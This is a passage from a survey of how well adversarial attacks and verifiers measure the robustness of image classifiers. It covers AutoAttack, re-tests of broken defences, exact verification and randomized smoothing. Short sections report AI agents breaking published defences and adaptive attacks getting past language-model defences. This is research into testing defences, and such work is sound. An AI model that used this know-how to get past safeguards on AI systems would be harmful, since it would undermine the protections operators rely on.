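optimality = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the best known curve)

R is the clean accuracy times the smallest budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. An attack scores 100% if it always finds the smallest known change, and 0% if it finds nothing within that budget.

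Under the L∞ limit, targeted Auto-PGD had the highest average scores on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The iterated form of FGSM, which uses a fixed step size, wasn't far behind at 94.6% and 98%. No attack reached 100% under any of the four distance measures, so combining attacks could still improve on the best of them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) tries this with ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest change.

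The scores are relative to the best result among the tested attacks, because nobody knows the smallest possible change for every image. If all the attacks missed the same adversarial examples, an attack could score 100% and still overestimate robustness.

Results varied much more between implementations of the same attack than between the leading attacks. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues observed that AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. The choice of loss was probably the most important setting, and a tester who wrote only "we used Auto-PGD" would have omitted it.

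Another gap appeared on CIFAR-10 under the L1 limit, which restricts the total change over all pixels. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code but only about 26% in the ART library. ART made five random starts by default instead of one, and these used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The limit on passes is partly responsible, since restarts don't weaken an attack that has enough passes to finish.

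Cinà and colleagues also found programs that crashed, but these are less likely to mislead a tester than programs that run normally and find few adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, therefore warns against relying on off-the-shelf attack code without checking it.

### Newer attacks and a million images

AutoAttack is slow, and later attacks can beat it slightly in less time. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). It raises the difference between two probabilities:

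loss = p_wrong − p_y

where p_wrong is the highest probability of any wrong class. Like Auto-PGD, it starts with steps of 2ε and shortens them, but on a fixed schedule.

They tested PMA on 29 of the top-ranked networks from RobustBench. With 100 steps, PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's accuracy on every network. In a timing test on one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. Combining PMA with a targeted version of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks, in about a quarter of the time. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, a sequence of 17 attacks lowered accuracy by up to 0.99 points more than AutoAttack did.

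AutoAttack had therefore missed some adversarial examples on these networks, but not many. As in the tests by Doldo and colleagues, however, the networks came from a ranking based on AutoAttack. The new loss also has a weakness that such networks wouldn't reveal. Its gradient is

∇loss = p_y × (gradient of cross-entropy) + p_wrong × (gradient of log p_wrong)

When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient and p_wrong both round to zero, so PMA's whole gradient vanishes. PMA could therefore fail on a network with very large logits, where the DLR loss would still work.

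Because PMA is fast, Xie and colleagues could attack a million images selected from a collection of captioned pictures. The pictures had no class labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's original answer, right or wrong. For the five top-ranked ImageNet networks, the share of unchanged answers was above 59% on the usual ImageNet test images but below 19% on the new ones. On the new images, this share was about 4 to 12 percentage points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy.

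The number of images can't be the main reason for this gap, though Xie and colleagues describe it as one between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. Running AutoAttack on the full set would have taken months, so they ran it on a random sample of 10,000 images, and only 16% to 18% of the predictions stayed the same. The kind of image must matter more. Many of the images may contain nothing from an ImageNet class, in which case the original prediction was a guess that a small change could easily overturn. Even so, a robustness score from one test set may not carry over to other images.

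### Ten attacks on image segmentation

AutoAttack was designed for models that give one answer per image. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", and testers have less experience with which attacks work. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity ran ten attacks on 22 models trained to be robust, with a budget of 8/255, and kept the most damaging result for each image.

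The table shows three models that segment street scenes. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over classes and then over images. DAG, PAdam-CE and SEA-JSD are three of the ten attacks.

| Training | Clean | DAG, short steps | PAdam-CE | SEA-JSD | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, half the examples adversarial | 49.63% | 45.29% | 1.09% | 0.74% | 0.02% |
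| PGD, all examples adversarial | 33.37% | 33.51% | 20.66% | 17.15% | 15.86% |
| SegPGD, all examples adversarial | 32.68% | 32.80% | 23.11% | 25.14% | 21.82% |

A tester who used only DAG with short steps would have found a drop of about four points on the DDC-AT model and might have called it robust. With steps three times as long, the same attack lowered the score to 20.80%, and all ten attacks together reduced it to almost zero. The best single attack also varied between models. SEA-JSD did more damage than PAdam-CE to the model trained with PGD, but less to the one trained with SegPGD. Halmosi and colleagues concluded that no attack dominated the others.

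The size of the drop also depended on the metric. For one model, the share of correctly classified pixels fell from 92.75% to 71.84%, while the average overlap score per image fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. Large objects and background make up most of the pixels, so an attack can make the model miss the small objects and still leave most pixels correctly classified.

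## How often have small drops disappeared under stronger attacks?

Most published defences that looked strong in their own papers lost much or all of their robustness when other researchers attacked them again. The main exception is adversarially trained networks, which usually lose only a few more points of accuracy. The implications for a new model also depend on how those researchers chose which defences to test.

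### Nine defences from one conference

The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted 13 papers on defences in 2018. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, using the threat model each paper had chosen. They did not select only the defences that looked suspicious.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Among these, accuracy fell to 0% for thermometer encoding, 0% for random resizing of images, and 9% for PixelDefend. A fourth defense transformed each image before classification, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Its strongest versions had a reported accuracy of more than 60%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by approximating the gradient through the transformation and averaging over its random choices.

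The fifth, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random units in the network. The original paper tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps, accuracy fell to 0% with perturbations of at most 0.031. The sixth paper proposed a detector for adversarial examples rather than a defence as such, and the detector missed those that the network misclassified with high confidence.

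The seventh, Defense-GAN, passes each handwritten digit through a generative network before classifying it. The attack succeeded on only 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect version of the defence would have 0% accuracy, because the generator can produce adversarial examples. The real version reproduces those images imperfectly, so many of the attacks fail.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031. A variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at a limit of 0.015, close to the originally reported figure.

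### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether these attacks were good enough. They selected 13 defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. None of the 13 was as robust as claimed. The inventors of 12 replied and confirmed the results.

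One of these defences, ensemble diversity, trains several networks together to make different predictions, in the hope that a single change to an image won't fool them all. The original paper reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of ε = 0.01. Its attacks took ten steps of ε/10, just enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
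|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times as long | 26% |
| The same, with 250 steps | 10% |
| The same, run three times per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 0% |

Changing PGD's settings removed 41 of the 48 points. The longer steps account for more than half of that, although the split depends on the order in which the testers made the changes. The inventors had tried several attacks, but these were all closely related to PGD, so they shared the same weakness. The search had been too short, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign that the defence masked its gradients.

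Other defences failed for different reasons. All the figures in the next table are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Reported | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Masked gradients | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Unsuitable loss | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup inference | Ignored part of the defence | 57% | 43.9% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the network's answer jumps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother slope from 20,000 small changes to the image and used it to run 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack had left a network with the same defence at 18.50%, so its fixed set of attacks had found much of the problem but not all of it.

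An attack can fail because its loss is unsuitable, even if it finds the maximum of that loss. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has a detector that can reject an input, but the defence uses only the detector for the predicted class. The original attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, which was unnecessarily hard. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. Another defence replaced the usual training loss with the distance to a target point for each class. Attacks that raised the cross-entropy loss did poorly, but one that worked directly on those distances reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

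Mixup inference blends the input with other random images and averages the network's predictions over the blends. The inventors' adaptive attack averaged adversarial examples that ordinary attacks had already produced, so it did not account for the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many blends, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the baseline model. The defence therefore added about one point to the baseline, not the 14 or so the original test suggested.

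An attack can also fail because it targets too many parts of a defence. One defence built from generative models combined four loss terms, and an attack on the whole system failed even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term had much influence on the prediction. They attacked that term, imitated the class scores of clean images to get past a detector, and lowered accuracy to 1%.

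These causes often occur together, so we can't count precisely from the re-tests how many defences failed for each reason. The re-tests do show that a poor adaptive attack is not enough to establish robustness. Tramèr and colleagues only needed to choose better among known techniques.

### A fixed attack on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a broader group of models from 35 papers. They used the original networks where available and retrained the others from released code. Of the 49 models without random outputs, 48 had lower accuracy than their papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported. Its reported accuracy came from a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

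Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, 16 were within 6 points of their reported accuracy, and the other nine fell by between 11.5 and 40 points. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell by 3 points. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models all used adversarial training or a variation on it.

However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a model belongs in the first group. ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, had a reported accuracy of 52.8% when combined with adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered this to 26.3%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, and suggested that the attack used in training was too weak to produce useful examples.

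Few of the drops reported in these papers were small. Across the 28 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 or 0.031, the smallest drop from the clean accuracy that Croce and Hein measured to the reported accuracy under attack was about 22 points. The four networks with the smallest drops, from 22 to 27 points, lost a further 11.5 to 40 points under AutoAttack. The next three, with drops of 27 to 28.5 points, lost only 3 to 5 more. This is a small group, but it suggests that an unusually good result on CIFAR-10 deserves more suspicion than an ordinary one.

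Small drops grew less on MNIST. Two networks had drops reported as 2 points at a budget of 0.3. Under AutoAttack, one drop grew to 4.4 points and the other to 8.5, but both networks still classified more than 90% of the digits correctly. MNIST digits are much easier to classify than photographs, so these results are only weak evidence about photographs.

The corrections were also modest for newer networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for ImageNet classifiers from the RobustBench ranking under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, both at a budget of 4/255. For 11 of these classifiers, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. None of the 11 had a small drop to begin with, since PGD alone lowered their accuracy by about 18 points or more. Like the networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, they came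 from a ranking based on AutoAttack.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent defence did well under AutoAttack but lost most of its accuracy in a re-test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. They also took predictions from the network's intermediate layers, which an attack on the final layer doesn't fully corrupt. They combined these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which was meant to stop one confident layer from determining the result. They reported that, without adversarial training, the network reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255.

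When an attack could change an image without limit, the altered image contained recognisable features of the target class, which was another reason to take the defence seriously. Many robust models have this property, and it suggests that the gradients are useful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained their own networks with the released code and attacked them in stages.

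| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack in the fourth row replaced CrossMax with a simple average, made adversarial examples for that easier-to-attack network, and used them against the real one. Accuracy was 21 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12 points lower on CIFAR-100 than under a direct PGD attack, so CrossMax had been masking the gradients. The random noise in the defence masked them too. On CIFAR-100, a drop of 16 points under AutoAttack became a drop of 50.

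The test used only 100 images per dataset, so the final CIFAR-10 figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is far too small to explain the fall from 61.8% to 11.3%.

The first version of this re-test reported near-zero accuracy, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could eventually reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. They now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

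Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. The corrected re-test used a different network, so the two results don't conflict, and Fort's figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of classes, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong classes as the network. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, some "successful" attacks aren't failures of the model, but two images are very little evidence that this happens often.

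### Attacks by AI agents

If AI agents could break defences by themselves, re-testing would depend less on which defences human experts found worth attacking. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well agents do this. They filtered about 612,000 preprints down to 211 papers that proposed clearly different defences and came with code. They could not get most of the code to run, even after a few hours' work. The remaining 46 papers provided 51 implementations.

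An agent received a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to produce adversarial examples. The defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. The agent worked through four tasks in order, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in this version of the study, show where it got stuck:

- It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the form the attack needed.
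- It obtained usable gradients for 22.
- It made FGSM work on 13.
- It broke 11 with PGD, or about 21%.

Of the 40 defences that survived, 29 had never faced an attack with usable gradients. Gradient masking was the most common problem in the 2018 re-test. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take steps but never found a way around the masking. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library.

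Later in the year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37%. Together, the agents broke 87% of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises with simple code. The difference suggests that messy code protected many of the defences better than their design did.

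The 37% is more a lower bound than an estimate of the share of weak defences. But a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't always refute the original paper, because some implementations were simplified or used poor settings.

These figures also describe the agents of 2025, and newer agents would probably break more defences. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Defences for language models have a similar record to those for images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 language-model defences with stronger adaptive attacks.

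### What base rate does the record support?

The failure rate in these re-tests doesn't represent all defences, let alone all models. Tramèr and colleagues chose only one defence for each idea. Carlini, Rando and colleagues included only a few versions of adversarial training, although researchers have published dozens. Both choices leave out many of the models most likely to withstand stronger attacks. Publication bias probably raises the failure rate further, since researchers who fail to break a defence have little to publish.

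Other biases make the defences' record look better than it should. Croce and Hein could not test some defences because their inventors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model. Most of the re-tested papers had also passed peer review at leading conferences. Carlini notes that many preprints have obvious flaws and never pass peer review.

However, peer review does not reliably catch defences that don't work. Carlini (2024) describes a defence that was accepted at a top conference but failed after a change to one line of code. Its inventors tried to fix it twice, and each time another one-line change broke it.

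The 2018 re-test is the least affected by the testers' choices, because it covered every eligible paper at one conference. All seven papers that relied on something other than adversarial training failed at least partly. Adding the 13 defences from 2020 makes 20, and none of them held up as claimed. In a random sample, 0 out of 20 would be compatible with a survival rate of up to about 14%, but these defences weren't randomly sampled, so that figure is only a rough guide. Still, a tester evaluating a new kind of defence that hasn't been independently re-tested should expect its reported accuracy to fall substantially.

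Judging by past results, a network trained adversarially with a strong attack will probably lose only a few points of accuracy under a better test and keep most of its robustness. In the mixed group of models that Croce and Hein tested, about one in four lost more than 10 points.

These rates don't apply to undefended networks, where a small drop is even more likely to come from a faulty test.

The size of the claimed drop matters as well as the type of model. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 networks, the smallest drop after AutoAttack was 30 points. Later models have done better, but those in *VanillaBench* still lose at least 18. No CIFAR-10 network in these re-tests lost as little as two points at 8/255 under the stronger attacks, although drops of four or five points have held up on MNIST.

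## How close does PGD come to the exact answer, and what can prove robustness?

A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. A proof supplies a lower bound. If a verifier proves that no allowed change to an image alters the model's correct answer, no future attack can break that image within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof, so

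certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

In the earlier example, a model classified 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and 940 of those stayed correct under PGD. If a verifier proves 930 of the 940 safe, true robust accuracy is between 93% and 94%, so even the strongest attack under that threat model would lower accuracy by only one to two points. If the verifier proves only 300 safe, the range is 30% to 94%. The small drop under PGD then doesn't show whether the model is robust, because the other 640 images might be fragile, or they might be safe but hard to prove safe.

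### Interval bounds on two hidden units

The simplest proofs track the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

margin = h₂ − h₁

The network's answer is right when the margin is positive. At the original input, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, so h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and the margin is 0.3. With a budget of 0.05, x₁ can range from 0.55 to 0.65 and x₂ from 0.35 to 0.45.

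1. h₁ is lowest at 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 and highest at 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.
2. h₂ is lowest at 0.55 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.4 and highest at 0.65 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.6.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

This is a proof for every point in the box, and it takes only a few additions.

With a budget of 0.1, the same steps put h₁ between 0 and 0.4 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. These bounds only guarantee a margin of at least −0.1, so they don't prove robustness, but the network is still robust. The inputs to both ReLUs are never negative in this box, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.1. The interval method gives a lower bound because it combines the lowest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no single input can meet both conditions.

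Interval bounds can prove this network robust only for budgets below 0.075, although the true limit is 0.15. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) found a similar gap on small digit classifiers with ordinary training. The best of several approximate methods could prove robustness only to less than half the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. So neither a failed proof nor a failed attack shows whether a network is robust.

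Better verifiers pass linear formulas from layer to layer instead of plain numbers, which lets terms such as x₁ cancel. If a ReLU could be either on or off within the box, they split the problem into those two cases and bound each one. They continue until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Certified training makes networks easier to verify by lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

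### Exact answers for small networks

Tjeng and colleagues wrote the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU's input x is between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal x when a is 1. These are the two branches of the ReLU, so the constraints describe the network exactly. A solver then looks for a point in the ε-ball where a wrong class scores higher than the right one. With enough time, it either finds such a point or proves that none exists.

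Finding the exact answer can take exponential time in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. But many ReLUs never switch between active and inactive within the ε-ball, and simple bounds can identify them in advance. One of the MNIST networks had 4,804 ReLUs, of which only 121 on average might switch, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 ReLUs that might switch, and verification took 136 seconds per image.

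The table shows accuracies, converted from the error rates that Tjeng and colleagues reported. A range in the last column means the solver ran out of time on some images.

| MNIST network | Budget | Clean | Under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, larger network | 0.1 | 98.81% | 97.38% | 97.26% to 97.27% |
| Certified training, smaller network | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
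| Adversarial training | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| Certified training, another method | 0.1 | 95.82% | 88.49% | 69.19% to 85.64% |
| Certified training, smaller network | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Certified training, smaller network | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Certified training, smaller network | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

In the first row, PGD lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, close to the true drop of about 1.5. At this budget, PGD was also within 0.7 points of the exact answer for the smaller certified network and the adversarially trained one. It did worse on the network in the fourth row, which used a different kind of certified training. For that network, the verifier found adversarial examples for at least 2.8% of the test images that PGD had failed to break.

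PGD's error also grew with the budget. The four smaller certified networks share a design and a training method, but each was trained for a different budget. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 9.8 points at 0.4. In the last row, the drop under PGD was 13 points, while the true drop was 23.

A CIFAR-10 network with certified training fell between these extremes. At 2/255 its accuracy under PGD was 51.77%, and its true robust accuracy was between 49.80% and 50.16%.

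Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest adversarial example to find out which ones PGD misses. PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They expected this because a closer adversarial example usually means that more of the ε-ball is adversarial, so more starting points lead to one. They pointed out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have its adversarial examples near the edge of the ball, which is where Zhou and colleagues later planted theirs.

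### The smallest change that works

An exact method can also find the smallest change that fools a network. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* with Reluplex, the verifier from the NP-completeness paper. They started from an adversarial example found by an attack and used Reluplex to check whether another existed closer to the original input. They repeated the check at other distances until they knew the smallest distance at which one existed to within 0.001.

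The network had three layers of 24 units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Ten images, each with the nine other digits as targets, made 90 cases. Reluplex finished 38 of them on the ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained version.

The attack was Carlini-Wagner, which also follows gradients but is designed to make the change as small as possible. In the cases that finished, the average change it found on the ordinary network was 0.042, and the true minimum was 0.038. On the adversarially trained network, the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. The attack's changes were about 12% larger than necessary on both networks.

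A 12% error in distance can change the result of a test at a fixed budget. If an image's nearest adversarial example is at 0.193 and the attack can't find one closer than 0.211, a test at 0.2 will wrongly count the image as robust. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The search had begun by moving away from the closest adversarial example and ended at one farther away, and random steps before the attack didn't help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too.

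The exact distances also gave direct evidence that adversarial training works. In the 35 cases where the exact computation finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these distances are exact, a weak attack can't explain the increase. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one. The networks are also tiny and the cases come from only ten images, so the factor of 4.2 may not apply to larger models.

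### PGD against the verifiers of 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* provides a more recent comparison. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples with PGD and then tries to prove safety with fast bounds. Its counterexample count therefore shows how many PGD could find. The other column gives the most found by any tool.

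| Benchmark | Found by PGD | Most found by any tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 33 | 33 |
| Image classifiers with certified training | 11 | 11 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 35 | 39 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 38 | 47 |
| Networks with hidden counterexamples | 0 | 45 |

On ordinary image classifiers, PGD found nearly all the counterexamples that the best verifiers found. This comparison may somewhat overstate PGD's success, because the tools left some cases unresolved, and those may contain counterexamples that nobody found. The last row covers a newer version of the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, which uses networks trained to defeat PGD. PGD's success on the other networks therefore doesn't show that it will work as well against a new defence.

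Another benchmark contained 200 CIFAR-10 cases that had survived 1,000 restarts of PGD with 100 steps each, at a budget of 1/255. No tool found a counterexample to any of them. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of them safe, which confirmed that PGD had not missed an adversarial example in those cases.

### The limits of size and budget

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. A tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

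How hard it is to prove robustness depends on the budget, the architecture and the training as well as the number of parameters. The largest network in the main track had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. The 200 cases at 1/255 came from small vision transformers with two or three layers and clean accuracies of about 60%, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of them unresolved after 100 seconds each.

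The clearest results for image classifiers come from six networks that Kaulen, one of the organisers, prepared with certified training. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, the lower end of each range is the certified accuracy. The upper end also counts the images on which the verifier timed out, since all of them might be safe.

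| Network | Budget | Clean | True robust accuracy | True drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% to 72.62% | 10.9 to 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% to 74.61% | 10.8 to 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% to 36.83% | 20.4 to 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% to 35.92% | 21.8 to 23.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% to 30.17% | 11.0 to 13.4 |
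| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% to 32.36% | 9.5 to 13.5 |

At 8/255, the ranges are less than 1.4 points wide, so the robust accuracy of those networks is known closely enough for practical purposes. At 2/255, it isn't clear which of the two networks is more robust. The wide one has a lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be higher than the other network's.

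Making these proofs possible also lowers accuracy. At 8/255, both networks misclassify more than 40% of unchanged images. Even though all six networks were trained to be easier to verify, each has a true drop of at least 9 points.

### When a proof is wrong

A verifier can have bugs. Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because these proofs often assume exact arithmetic while the network rounds its numbers. Suppose a verifier correctly proves that the margin is never below 0.000001 in exact arithmetic. If rounding shifts the computed scores by more than that, the network can still give a wrong answer somewhere in the box.

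Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, so one tool could prove that a property held while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required every input to be exactly within the allowed region. They still gave points for a counterexample whose outputs missed the target by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample could no longer count against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that results very close to a decision boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

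The competition recorded many errors. α,β-CROWN had one penalty, on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and another tool, nnenum, had 58. These totals include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply a valid one, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

Some "safe" verdicts aren't proofs. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for their extremes, and its developer describes its verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 properties of image generators, other tools found 12 counterexamples and SobolBox found 10. It received two penalties, probably for declaring two unsafe cases safe.

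Other errors may have gone unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than the overall winner. The organisers counted these as correct because nobody had a counterexample. ACT may have been right, but it had ten penalties on other benchmarks. A false proof would also have been hard to catch on these cases, because those with easy counterexamples had already been filtered out using PGD. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

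### Proof by adding noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) builds a smoothed classifier from an existing one. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original network on the copies and returns the most common answer. This method doesn't require analysing the network's units, so it can work with much larger models.

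Suppose the network gives the correct answer on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays correct for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16 on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

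The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. If noise lands on the correct side with probability p, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image. An attacker who moves the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the noise lands on each side half the time. With any smaller change, the correct answer still has a majority.

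The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so PGD may still fool the original network with a much smaller change.

The guarantee is also statistical, because p has to be estimated from samples. If the network is right on 990 of 1,000 noisy copies, the estimate of p is 0.99, but a tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.976. At that confidence, the tester can claim a radius of about 0.99 instead of 1.16. More samples would bring the two radii closer together.

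A Euclidean radius isn't directly comparable with a limit on each pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a change of Euclidean length ε√3072, or about 55ε. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers every allowed change only when ε is at most about 5.3/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than 1/255. Smoothing can give a useful guarantee on large images against changes with a small Euclidean length, but it would need a much larger radius to prove robustness to every change allowed in a PGD test at 4/255.

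### How much the best models lose

Exact answers are rare for large networks, so the best reference point for a new model is other models' accuracy under strong attacks. RobustBench ranks more than 120 models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. Even that network's accuracy drops about 20 points, from about 94% on clean images to about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

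The table adds other strong networks. The CIFAR-10 rows are from a March 2026 copy of the ranking in Talluri, and the ImageNet rows are from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which tested networks on 1,000 images. The ImageNet rows leave out some of the ranking's top networks.

| Network | Budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
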